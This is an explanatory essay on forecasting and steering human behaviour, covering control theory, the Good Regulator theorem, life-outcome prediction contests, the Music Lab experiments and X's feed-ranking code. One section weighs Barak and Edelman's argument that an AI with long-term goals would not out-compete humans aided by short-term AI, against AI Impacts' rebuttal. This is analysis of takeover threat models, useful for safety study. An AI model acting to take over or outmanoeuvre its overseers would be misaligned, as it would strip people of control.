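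An opponent reacts on purpose. If an opponent can move the target between 0 and 10 after seeing each choice, the decision-maker keeps incurring losses from both missing the target and moving. Good short forecasts can even hurt here, since a chess player who looks only one move ahead will take a queen offered as bait.

The model also assumes that the decision-maker can correct a mistake in the next period. Farmers cannot, as AEA's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary from the American Economic Association, points out. They choose a crop at the start of the season and have to live with it. If *X* must stay fixed for *N* periods and every period counts equally, the choice that minimizes the expected loss is

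$$X=\frac{\mu_0+\mu_1+\dots+\mu_{N-1}}{N}$$

The guess about the last period now carries as much weight as the guess about the first, and better forecasts that arrive after planting are useless. (Raising α does not capture this, because a high α makes the first choice expensive too.)

An election falls somewhere in between, because a campaign can correct its course only until polling day. If the cost of shifting public opinion grows with the square of the shift, as the cost of moving does in the model, then a ten-point shift in the final week costs ten times as much as the same shift spread evenly over ten weeks. A campaign that discovers its problem late may know what to do but be unable to afford it. The model also treats a tiny miss as nearly harmless, which doesn't fit an election, where a candidate who falls one vote short loses the whole contest.

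### Does intelligence help less with long-term goals?

While Millner and Heyen ask how much a long forecast is worth, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, is about who can make one. Barak and Edelman argue that in any complicated situation, forecast errors grow with the horizon until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Skill helps most in a middle range, where events are not obvious but can still be predicted. Beyond that range, a superhuman forecaster and a competent human would both use the rule of thumb.

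Barak and Edelman apply this to a contest between two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other made up entirely of AI. They accept that AI will far outperform humans at engineering, because people can judge a bridge design or a piece of software soon after it is finished. They expect an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage, if any, because its extra ability would have to show in strategies that take years to produce results. If so, humans equipped with short-term AI could compete with an AI that has long-term goals.

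Their evidence comes from Sweden, where the military tested nearly all young men. On a scale from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5, doctors scored 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. The executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Leaders do not come from the top 0.1% of scores, as Barak and Edelman argue they would if leading a large organization depended mainly on processing information.

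This is weak evidence for the claim. Among chief executives, scores rise with company size, from 5.8 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.2 in medium-sized firms and 6.7 in the largest. Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as longer-horizon decisions, so by their definition this trend runs counter to the claim. The scores come from Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, who used the intelligence tests and the military's ratings of leadership potential. They concluded that mayors and members of parliament are as strongly selected for ability as people in elite occupations.

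In their survey for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson suggest another explanation for the Swedish scores. If a chief executive also needs charisma, and the most charismatic candidates are not always the cleverest, companies will hire people with lower test scores even if intelligence is very useful in the job. They also think Barak and Edelman misdescribe the effect of chaos, which lowers the benefit of each extra bit of intelligence but not necessarily the skill needed to do well.

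Calendar time is also a poor measure of how hard a forecast is, and AI Impacts wants the horizon to reflect how chaotic the system is. A pinball becomes unpredictable within seconds, while the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may stay predictable for 100,000 years. AI Impacts doubts that humans with short-term AI could compete with a superintelligence, partly because humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and that seems right to me.

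### A chain of short-term wins

Barak and Edelman doubt strategies that only make sense as a whole, like a queen sacrifice whose benefit comes ten moves later. They contrast these with "greedy" strategies, in which every step makes measurable progress. Greedy strategies don't need long forecasts, so they can work even when the distant future is unpredictable. Someone who improves a result by 1% a week will have improved it by 68% after a year, without forecasting more than a week ahead.

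Barak and Edelman could answer that humans with short-term AI can collect short-term wins too. That answer works well for two rival companies but less well for a platform and its user, because the platform has short-term AI and the user usually doesn't.

They are also sceptical that intelligence helps much with manipulation, and mention how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone. But owners train dogs by rewarding them each time they drop something on command, and after enough repetitions the dog drops the bone too. The owner has to see what the dog just did, but doesn't need to forecast its behaviour next month.

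A chain of short steps is much less reliable if a step can fail irreversibly. If every week also carries a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving the year is only 59%. Barak and Edelman use the same arithmetic to explain why training an AI on distant rewards is hard. If each action has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of actions. A recommender avoids this difficulty by learning from every click, but then its training doesn't favour sequences of clicks that lead to any particular outcome.

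Barak and Edelman illustrate this with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word of human writing. Once a text has repeated "blah" ten times, another "blah" is very easy to predict. A model that planned ahead to make its own predictions come true might therefore fill the page with "blah", accepting a few bad predictions at the start. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately. Likewise, we shouldn't expect a myopic recommender to give up clicks today to make its users more predictable next year. If its users do change, how they change is a by-product of what gets clicks.

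### Does a good regulator need a model?

"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System," a 1970 paper by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, proves something much narrower than its title suggests. If a good regulator needed a model in the everyday sense, steering people would require a deep understanding of them.

In their setting, a system is in some state *S*, the regulator chooses an action *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. For a heated room, *S* could be the weather, *R* the heater's setting and *Z* the indoor temperature. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

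$$H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and is zero if the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action *R* in a given state *S*, so *R* = *h*(*S*) for some function *h*, which they call a model.

For the proof, suppose that in mild weather the regulator sometimes sets the heater to low, which gives 20 degrees, and sometimes turns it off, which gives 19. If 20 degrees is the more common outcome overall, always choosing low would make it even more common and reduce the entropy. So a regulator that mixes actions with different outcomes cannot be the best. If the actions lead to the same outcome, mixing them has no benefit, and the simplest regulator always uses one of them.

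A "model" in this sense can be a list of three heater settings: high when the room is cold, low when it is mild, and off when it is hot. It needs no forecast or explanation of why the room cools down. Even a regulator that never changes its action counts as a model if that action gives the same outcome in every state. "Good" means that the outcome has low entropy, not that it is desirable. If a heater reliably keeps the room at 45 degrees, the outcome has zero entropy and the heater counts as good.

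The theorem does imply that a good regulator's actions must depend on the state wherever the state makes a difference. In the Lorenz experiment, pushes in random directions didn't meet this requirement. The requirement also explains a weakness of thermostats that Conant and Ashby recognized. A thermostat responds to the room's temperature and not to the weather outside, so it acts only after the room has become a little too cold. A regulator that responds only to errors can keep them small but can't eliminate them.

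A feed's ranking model maps a user's recent behaviour to a list of posts, which may be enough for collecting clicks. The data-rate theorem would limit its ability to steer beliefs, because clicks reveal so little about them.

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proved a stronger version of the theorem, in which the regulator must store information from its data before it receives one of many possible goals. If the range of goals is wide enough, it must keep everything the data reveal about the system's state. By this standard, a shallow model is enough for a system that only pursues clicks, but not for one that must be ready to steer people towards any goal its owner might name.

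## The Fragile Families Challenge and the Music Lab: forecasting people and steering them

A system that could forecast people's lives from a rich enough record would need less feedback. In 2017, hundreds of researchers entered the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that tested how good such forecasts can be. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000, and included interviews with parents, teachers and the children, tests of the children, and observations made in their homes.

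Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe what the teams had to work with. There were 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grade point average (GPA), the child's grit, the family's material hardship, whether it had been through an eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams saw these outcomes for half of the families, built models from them, and predicted the rest. The organizers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them by

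$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where *y*ᵢ is what happened to family *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average among the training families. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0.

The best R² scores were about 0.2 for GPA and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, including eviction. At 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average every time. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the eviction rate in the training data as 6%. At that rate, if a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated, an R² of 0.05 means that families who were later evicted had an average predicted risk of about 11%, compared with about 6% for the others.

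A regression with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. Three of the variables described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or a closely related measure, at age 9. The teams used very different methods, yet for every outcome their two most dissimilar entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the actual outcomes, so the choice of method is unlikely to explain the result. The task was easier than real forecasting because the teams could learn from other children's outcomes at age 15.

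### Charles in the basement

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately chose many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. They also split the expected squared error into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]=\underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}}+\underbrace{E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

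Here *X* is everything the survey recorded about a child, *Y* is the child's GPA and *f̂* is the model. Irreducible error is how much GPA varies among children with identical records. Learning error is how far the model's prediction is from the average GPA of such children. Despite its name, irreducible error would shrink if the survey asked better questions. But extra questions also make learning harder. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no answers, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible records, far more than the people who have ever lived, so a model has to ignore some differences between records and may ignore ones that matter.

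The interviews revealed several kinds of information that the models lacked. An elderly neighbour got a girl named Lola ready for school every morning while Lola's mother was in trouble, but the survey had not asked about such neighbours. Lola's GPA was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. Hennessey had picked the lowest of four answers about how close she felt to her mother, but the scale didn't go low enough to describe a relationship in which they fought physically. Bella's father died after the last interview that the models could use.

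Charles had a predicted GPA of 3.15 and reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from working in the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered. Her task was easier than that of the 160 teams that failed to predict his GPA from 12,942 variables, because she could see how he was doing and change where he worked, and a bad term was reversible. Feedback would have helped Bella much less, since nobody could bring her father back.

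Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions of life outcomes to usually be poor, at least with survey data. They allow two possible exceptions: outcomes that can be predicted well from an earlier measurement of the same thing, and predictions over very short horizons, such as one day. Click-through prediction usually fits both exceptions.

### Six million Danes

The 4,242 families in the Challenge may be too few for modern machine learning. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, used Danish government records on about six million people. They turned each person's jobs, income, addresses and diagnoses into a sequence of events resembling a text, and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on these sequences. One task for their model, life2vec, was to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would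 die within four years.

Savcisens and colleagues contrast their result with the Challenge and conclude that accurate individual predictions are possible after all. Their model scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect yes-or-no predictions, and beat the alternatives by 11%. That is a real improvement, but the contrast is weaker than it looks. The square of a correlation is roughly comparable to R², and 0.41 squared is 0.17, about what the Challenge teams achieved for grades. (The comparison is loose, partly because the score includes a correction for people who emigrated or went missing.)

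Media coverage gave a more impressive number, an accuracy of about 79%. This applies to a test group in which half the people died, while in reality more than 95% of the age group survived. Suppose 2% die and the model is right about 79% of both those who die and those who live. Among 10,000 people, it would correctly flag 158 of the 200 deaths but also flag 2,058 survivors. Only about 7% of the people it flagged would die. Such a model could be useful to a life insurer, but it can't reliably predict an individual's death. The data also has gaps. Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* mentions that some groups are less likely to have extensive health and employment records.

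A Dutch contest has since put this kind of model up against simpler ones on the same task. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government registers covering the whole population, and others used a survey with 1,382 usable respondents. The organizers scored entries by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who did have a child) with recall (the share of actual parents whom the model identified):

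$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The best register model, an ensemble of decision trees (a standard method), had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 0.59. A life2vec-type transformer and a language model given each life as a story both scored 0.57. The teams submitted these entries in 2024, so newer language models might do better. More data of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, since the winning model improved very little beyond about 100,000 training cases.

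The much smaller survey produced the better predictions, with an F1 of 0.76. Part of that lead comes from using F1, which tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. In the survey group, 22% had a child, against 15% in the registers. When the organizers equalized the rates, the survey score fell to 0.63. But the survey model made smaller errors when both models predicted the same people. Its advantage came largely from a question about whether and when people intended to have a child. A regression using that answer alone scored 0.64 and beat most of the survey entries.

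*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most optimistic recent result, though on a different task. It trained a language model on the histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey to predict the next event in a person's life. The model got both the type of event and the person's age right 35% of the time, against 15% for a decision-tree method. For the type of event alone, the gap was much smaller, 62% against 58%, so the language model was mainly better at timing. The task is also easier than the Challenge's, because it assumes that some event comes next, and some events follow almost automatically, as the end of military service follows its start. The Challenge teams had to predict whether a particular misfortune would occur at all.

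| Study | What the model predicts | Best result | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salganik and colleagues | Grades at 15, from data up to age 9 | R² of about 0.2 | Four-variable regression, slightly lower |
| Savcisens and colleagues | Death within four years, ages 30 to 55 | Matthews correlation of 0.41 | Older methods, 11% behind |
| Sivak and colleagues, registers | A child within three years | F1 of 0.59 | Basic demographics, 0.19 |
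| Sivak and colleagues, survey | A child within three years | F1 of 0.76 | Stated intentions, 0.64 |
| Liu and colleagues | Type and age of the next life event | 35% correct | Decision trees, 15% |

The scores in the table cannot be ranked against each other, but later work has not overturned the Challenge's main result. New kinds of information can help a good deal, as the question about intentions did. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays by Britons born in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. But nobody has shown that a bigger model can use an ordinary record of somebody's life to predict with confidence what will happen to that person years later.

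### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

Nobody can rerun Bella's adolescence to see whether it would turn out the same way, but researchers can do something close to that with songs. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website called the Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

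Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the participants who saw no counts and so chose independently.

The researchers measured how unpredictable a song was by comparing its market share *m* in every pair of worlds and averaging the differences. With eight worlds there are 28 pairs, so for song *i*

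$$u_i=\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\left|m_{i,j}-m_{i,k}\right|$$

A song's success varied more between these worlds than between random halves of the independent group. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid, and outcomes became even less predictable and hits even bigger. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts (2009) later found much the same with a different pool of participants.

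Knowing how good a song is gives only limited help in predicting its success, because a song that gets more downloads early by luck then attracts more listeners. If two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its current share of downloads, the shares eventually settle. But either song's final share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%, so knowing the exact quality of both songs doesn't help predict the winner.

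A forecaster who waits does much better. If the two songs stand at 50 downloads each, the final split will be within about five percentage points of even roughly two times in three. This is the opposite of the Lorenz model, where a measurement loses its value as time passes. Here, history accumulates and the market gets harder to move. (The Music Lab's listeners also had tastes of their own, so quality counted for more than in this toy example.)

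Outside the laboratory, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how often people would share a link on Twitter. With data from 852 million tweets, their best model reached an R² of 0.48, while a model using only information about the content reached less than 0.05. Nearly all of the best model's success came from how widely people had shared the same user's earlier tweets.

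They then simulated a similar network, in which they knew exactly how contagious each item was and who had posted it first. When all items were equally contagious, predictions based on this information had an R² of about 0.93. When contagiousness varied by 15% between items, the R² fell to 0.60, probably because the more contagious items had larger and more erratic outcomes. The remaining error came entirely from the randomness they had built into how items spread.

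Martin and colleagues exclude "peeking", or predicting an item's final popularity from how it does at first. Peeking works much better than forecasting in advance, but a studio can't use it to learn how to make a hit. They grant that it can help marketers adjust a campaign that is already running. A recommender system can also adjust as it goes, by trying a video on a small audience and promoting it if people watch.

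### Turning the chart upside down

A market that magnifies early luck should also magnify an early push. In the example with two songs, adding eight fake downloads at the start gives the favoured song 9 of the 10 downloads and an expected final share of 90%. Adding the same eight when each song already has 50 downloads raises its expected share only to 54%. Someone who acts early can therefore strongly influence which song wins without knowing which would have won otherwise.

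Salganik and Watts tried something similar on 12,207 real listeners in an experiment published in 2008 as *Leading the Herd Astray*. They first let the market run normally until a ranking had formed. Then they reversed the ranking in two new worlds by swapping the download counts of the top and bottom songs, the second and second-from-bottom songs, and so on. Another world kept the true counts. They did not intervene again, and in every world new downloads added to the counts participants saw.

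For most songs, the false popularity became real. Songs that the researchers had promoted did better than they otherwise would have, and songs that they had demoted did worse. The researchers could steer the songs' popularity without being able to forecast each song's final share in an undisturbed market.

But the very best songs climbed back over time, so the inverted ranking didn't last across the whole market. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an article in the American Journal of Sociology, describes how this can happen. Many people follow the crowd, but a substantial number choose what they think is best. Their choices make the better option look more popular, which leads others to choose it too, until it takes the lead. Whether a false ranking survives depends on how many people ignore it and how much better the demoted option is.

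Participants in the inverted worlds also downloaded fewer songs in total, presumably because the false ranking led them to songs they didn't like enough to keep. A platform that depends on engagement would have noticed the drop and had a reason to undo the inversion. Pursuing engagement conflicts with pushing people towards something they don't want, at least until their tastes change, and the experiment offers no evidence that anyone's tastes changed.

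Salganik and Watts altered the counts only once, so they were steering in open loop. Rewriting the counts every day might have kept the best songs down for longer, but they would probably have kept losing downloads. Steering towards quality looks easier. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues ran a market of science stories and found that ranking them by estimated quality instead of popularity made success more predictable, even though participants could still see other people's ratings. As with the controlled Lorenz model, whoever controls the ranking can make outcomes easier to forecast.

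### Chaos, ignorance and noise

A forecast of human behaviour can fail because of chaos, because the forecaster lacks data, or because some of what happens is truly random. In a chaotic system, even a forecaster who knows all the rules eventually fails. With missing data, the outcome depends on something the forecaster could have measured but didn't, such as Lola's neighbour. With true randomness, two people who were identical atom for atom, in identical surroundings, could still turn out differently.

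The Fragile Families Challenge cannot separate these causes, because it produced one number for everything the models failed to predict. The interviews showed that missing data was part of the problem, but not how large a part. Bella's father's death could not have been predicted from the survey. Perhaps a doctor could have predicted it, or perhaps it depended on an accident of timing that no one could have foreseen.

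The question about intentions in the Dutch contest shows that the registers lacked useful information. To estimate the role of chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and luck. Luck determined how quickly couples conceived, whether pregnancies survived, and whether contraception failed. A model given everything except the luck reached an F1 of 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey group, depending mainly on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception. The best real model scored 0.76, so these chance events explain only part of its errors.

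Even this estimate doesn't isolate true randomness. Sivak and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they count as luck may reflect measurable differences in genes or environment. A conception that looks random to a demographer might also result from chaotic motion in the body. And the simulation leaves out luck in meeting a partner or keeping a job, so the real ceiling on prediction could be lower.

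Salganik and colleagues argue that the unpredictability in the Music Lab is inherent, and that more knowledge about the songs or the participants could not remove it. The experiment strongly supports the claim about songs, because the same 48 songs differed in popularity from world to world. The claim about participants is too strong. The groups were alike on average, but each world had different people arriving in a different order. A forecaster who knew every participant's taste and when they would arrive might have predicted much of the result. The experiment does isolate amplification, because the only difference between the two conditions was whether people could see each other's choices. Amplifying small differences is one ingredient of chaos, but a market that settles down after a few thousand downloads isn't chaotic in the Lorenz sense.

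None of these studies followed nearly identical people closely enough to measure a Lyapunov exponent. Poor forecasts of life outcomes are therefore weak evidence that people are chaotic, since missing data would produce the same low scores.

What a controller should do about a failed forecast depends on why it failed. More data helps if the forecaster lacked information, and more frequent corrections help if the system is chaotic. If the outcome is truly random, the controller can only wait for it and respond. That works well for a song that has slipped down the chart, but not at all for a birth, which can't be undone.

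## X's For You feed: ranking posts by predicted reactions

X, formerly Twitter, makes new predictions about its users whenever they open its main feed, For You. Each prediction estimates how the user will react to a single post in the next few seconds. If it's wrong, the user scrolls past a dull post and the system shows another. X has published much of the feed's code, so outsiders can follow a prediction from start to finish.

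### What X has released

Elon Musk, who controls X, promised in January 2026 to publish the feed's code and repeat this every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The January release showed how the parts fit together but included only example code for Phoenix, the model that finds and ranks posts. X called that code representative of the model it uses internally, apart from changes that help it run at scale. In May, X added a small trained version of Phoenix that anyone can run.

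The most informative release came on 13 August. It included the code that trains and runs Phoenix and the weights X gives each kind of reaction (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). X has since changed some of those weights. Peter Mick, who goes through every release with the help of the AI model Claude, describes the early December version in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

*What's missing*, an anonymous guide, notes that the August release left out the trained parameters of the full Phoenix model and the live index of posts it searches. Outsiders therefore know the scoring formula but cannot calculate a real post's score for a real user. They also cannot confirm from the code alone that the live service runs it. In July, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

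### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

According to the README file of X's code (X, 2026), when someone opens the feed, a server loads their recent actions and the list of accounts they follow. The server then gathers candidate posts from two main sources. Thunder, which keeps recent posts in memory, supplies those from followed accounts, and Phoenix searches for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

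For this search, Phoenix turns the user and every post into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It picks the posts whose vectors have the largest dot product with the user's vector:

$$s(u,i)=\sum_j u_j\,v_{ij}$$

Here *u*ⱼ is the *j*th number for the user and *v*ᵢⱼ is the *j*th number for post *i*. If the third number represented an interest in football, a fan and a post about a match would both have large values there, and their product would raise the total. Training sets the numbers, without anyone assigning them meanings, so that users are close to the posts they tend to react to. The method is fast because the system can compute the posts' vectors in advance.

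Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts or with muted words. A transformer, the same type of network as life2vec, takes the user's recent actions and the remaining posts and estimates the probability of each reaction to each post. X's README lists fifteen reactions, from liking and replying to blocking the author and reporting the post. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walkthrough of the code, there were about sixty predictions by August, including how many seconds the user would spend looking.

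The system multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results. It then adjusts the total in several ways. Posts by strangers keep only 75% of their score, and so do replies and reposts by people the user follows. An author who already has *k* higher-ranked posts in the feed gets a multiplier that fits the formula

$$0.25+0.75\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^k$$

so the author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. Another step spreads out posts that resemble each other. X writes in the README that it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics. That may be true of the transformer, but people chose these multipliers by hand.

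The system selects 50 of the few thousand candidates and displays 35. The spare 15 fill the gaps when final checks remove spam or violent posts. A server also records the displayed posts so that later requests can leave them out.

The user's reactions are added to the history that Phoenix takes as input next time, and they also serve as training examples. According to code comments that Antipov describes, negative reactions affect the ranking only if X had placed the post in the user's home feed. If people open a post from a link in a group chat and report it, their reports should not affect the ranking, though they could still affect moderation. The ranker therefore learns from negative reactions only when they are responses to its own choices, like a controller in a closed loop.

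### From a score to a probability

For each reaction, a click-through model first produces a raw score *z*, which can be any number. The logistic function turns it into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −4.6 gives about 1%. The standard way to train the model is to minimize log loss. If *y* is 1 when the user reacted and 0 when the user did not, the loss on one display is

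$$\ell=-\big[y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

If a model predicts a 1% chance of a like, its log loss is 4.6 if the like happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. A model that always predicts 50% has a log loss of 0.69 either way, which is far worse on average when likes are rare.

If users like posts of a certain kind a fraction *q* of the time, the average log loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly *p* = *q*, so exaggerated predictions raise the loss. Training moves the model toward this value by changing the score *z* in proportion to *y* − *p* after each display. At a prediction of 1%, a like pushes the score up by 0.99 units and an ignored post pushes it down by 0.01. If one display in a hundred gets a like, the one upward push and the ninety-nine downward pushes cancel. If likes become more common, the upward pushes outweigh the downward ones until the prediction has caught up, even if the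 model has no information about why the rate changed.

### Scoring two posts

The table uses some of X's weights from August. The probabilities are invented. One post is a holiday photo from an account the user follows, and the other is an angry political post by a stranger.

| Reaction | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: adds | Political post: probability | Political post: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
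| Like | 0.5 | 8% | 0.040 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.010 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.005% | −0.012 |
| Total | | | 0.056 | | 0.130 |

The political post ranks higher, even after the discount for posts from strangers lowers its score to 0.098. The user is four times as likely to like the photo, but a reply, whether friendly or angry, has ten times the weight of a like.

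Small changes can reverse the order. If the predicted chance of "not interested" rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, perhaps because the user had dismissed similar posts, the political post would fall to 0.044 before the discount. X's choice of weights could also put the photo on top without any change in the predictions. X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the author and the user follow each other, which would give the photo a score of 0.131 if it applied here.

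The weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will react, and reports have large weights because they are so rare. On average, the predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so for a typical post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. After the August release, people divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Some press coverage, including *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), also presented the weights as points for each action. X's developers added a comment the next day to correct this.

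### Showing a post to find out

If a ranker always shows the posts with the highest estimates, it gets no evidence when it scores a new kind of post too low, because nobody sees the post or reacts to it. Exploration means showing some posts with uncertain estimates to learn how people react to them.

In the August code, X can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to about the 15th or 16th place in the feed. Mick reports that by December X had raised the follower limit to 50,000, and the boost covered a post's first two hours or first 200 views. The system also tested these posts only on people who read their language. The user may see one worse post halfway down the feed, but the system gets a measurement it would otherwise lack.

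The August code also contains a more systematic method, a multi-armed bandit, which X had switched off by default. It keeps a range of plausible like rates for each candidate post, draws a rate at random from each range, and shows the post with the highest draw. Posts with few views have wide ranges, so they are sometimes shown even when their like rate so far is low.

Suppose an established post reliably gets likes on 3% of views, while a new post has had 20 views and no likes. If every like rate was equally plausible to begin with, the chance that the new post is really better is

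$$(1-0.03)^{21}\approx 53\%$$

so the bandit would still show it about half the time. After 200 views without a like, the chance falls to 0.2% and the bandit all but gives up. (The starting assumption flatters new posts, since very high like rates are rare. A more realistic one would make the bandit give up sooner.)

A recommender lacks the ready-made model that the Lorenz controller had, so it learns through exploration which way its pushes move users. But each trial ends when the user likes the post or scrolls on. A trial can therefore show that a post about a miracle diet gets likes, but not what a month of such posts does to the reader.

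### How quickly the loop runs

X's feed can adapt to a user without retraining. The transformer takes the user's latest actions as input, so if somebody starts liking sailing posts at lunchtime, the predictions can change that afternoon. There is a short delay because the system stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes after a full ranking. A user who refreshes within that time usually gets a new selection from the same scores.

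Changing the parameters takes longer, because the system has to collect reactions, compute the training steps and copy the results to the machines that answer requests. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, described a fast way to do this in its 2022 paper *Monolith*. Older systems trained on large batches of data and updated the live model only occasionally, while Monolith trained continuously on new reactions. It sent out new values for recently active users and items about every minute, and updated the parameters shared by everyone about once a day. In a test on a public set of advertising clicks, shortening the interval between updates from five hours to half an hour improved the predictions slightly.

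A transformer that takes a person's recent actions as input can keep up with changes in that person's interests with less frequent retraining than older systems needed. It still needs retraining to learn about things that are new to everyone, such as a new slang word or a celebrity who was unknown last week.

X's staff also adjust the weights over weeks. The weight on "not interested" was −43.2 in August. Mick gives −47.52 for late September, −52.272 for mid-October, −53.07 for early November and −55.72 for early December. The September and October changes are increases in size of exactly 10%, and the December change is almost exactly 5%. Such round steps suggest that staff make a small change, check the results and adjust again, rather than derive the weights from a theory of what users want. Large platforms usually do this with randomized tests. If X does work this way, its staff are part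 of a second closed loop around the first.

### What the model holds about a person

The example configuration quoted in skills.cat's *x algo ml* gives the transformer a user's last 128 actions. A heavy user could take that many actions in a day. The full model may use more actions, since X scaled down much of what it published. The system also keeps a learned vector for each user that lasts beyond the recent history. X's servers load other data too, including followed topics, the user's IP address, which accounts follow each other, and the posts the system has recently served.

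All fifteen predictions listed in the README are about reactions to the post in question. None is about what a user believes or regrets, or whether the user will come back next month. Some of these reactions have lasting effects. For example, someone who follows an author will get that author's posts from Thunder for months. X gives the prediction of a follow a weight of 4, but the model estimates only the chance that the user will tap the follow button.

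X also designed the transformer so that candidate posts cannot affect one another's scores, which makes the scores stable enough to store and reuse. This also prevents the model from scoring one post higher because it would make the user more receptive to another. A later step does take the rest of the feed into account, but only to add variety by spreading out similar posts.

The vectors can still reflect politics or mood. If a user often replies to one party's politicians, the user's vector will come to reflect that, since it helps predict the next reply. The system can then exploit a political leaning, or a weakness for arguments, that appears nowhere in its code, but only as far as the trait affects reactions to posts. It would treat two users who like and skip the same posts alike, even if they hold opposite views for very different reasons.

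### Weak predictions and large totals

X's recent releases offer a partial check on Narayanan's 2023 argument that feeds predict individuals poorly but work well in the aggregate. The releases omit reaction rates but contain some hints. According to the developers' comment, reports are less than a thousandth as common as likes. The December code also includes a rule, not yet switched on, that would penalize strangers' posts with more than 7 reposts per 100 likes, so the usual ratio is presumably lower. If users like 1% of the posts they see, which is a high estimate by Narayanan's figures, they typically repost fewer than one in 1,400 and report fewer than one in 100,000. No model could confidently predict that a given person is about to do either.

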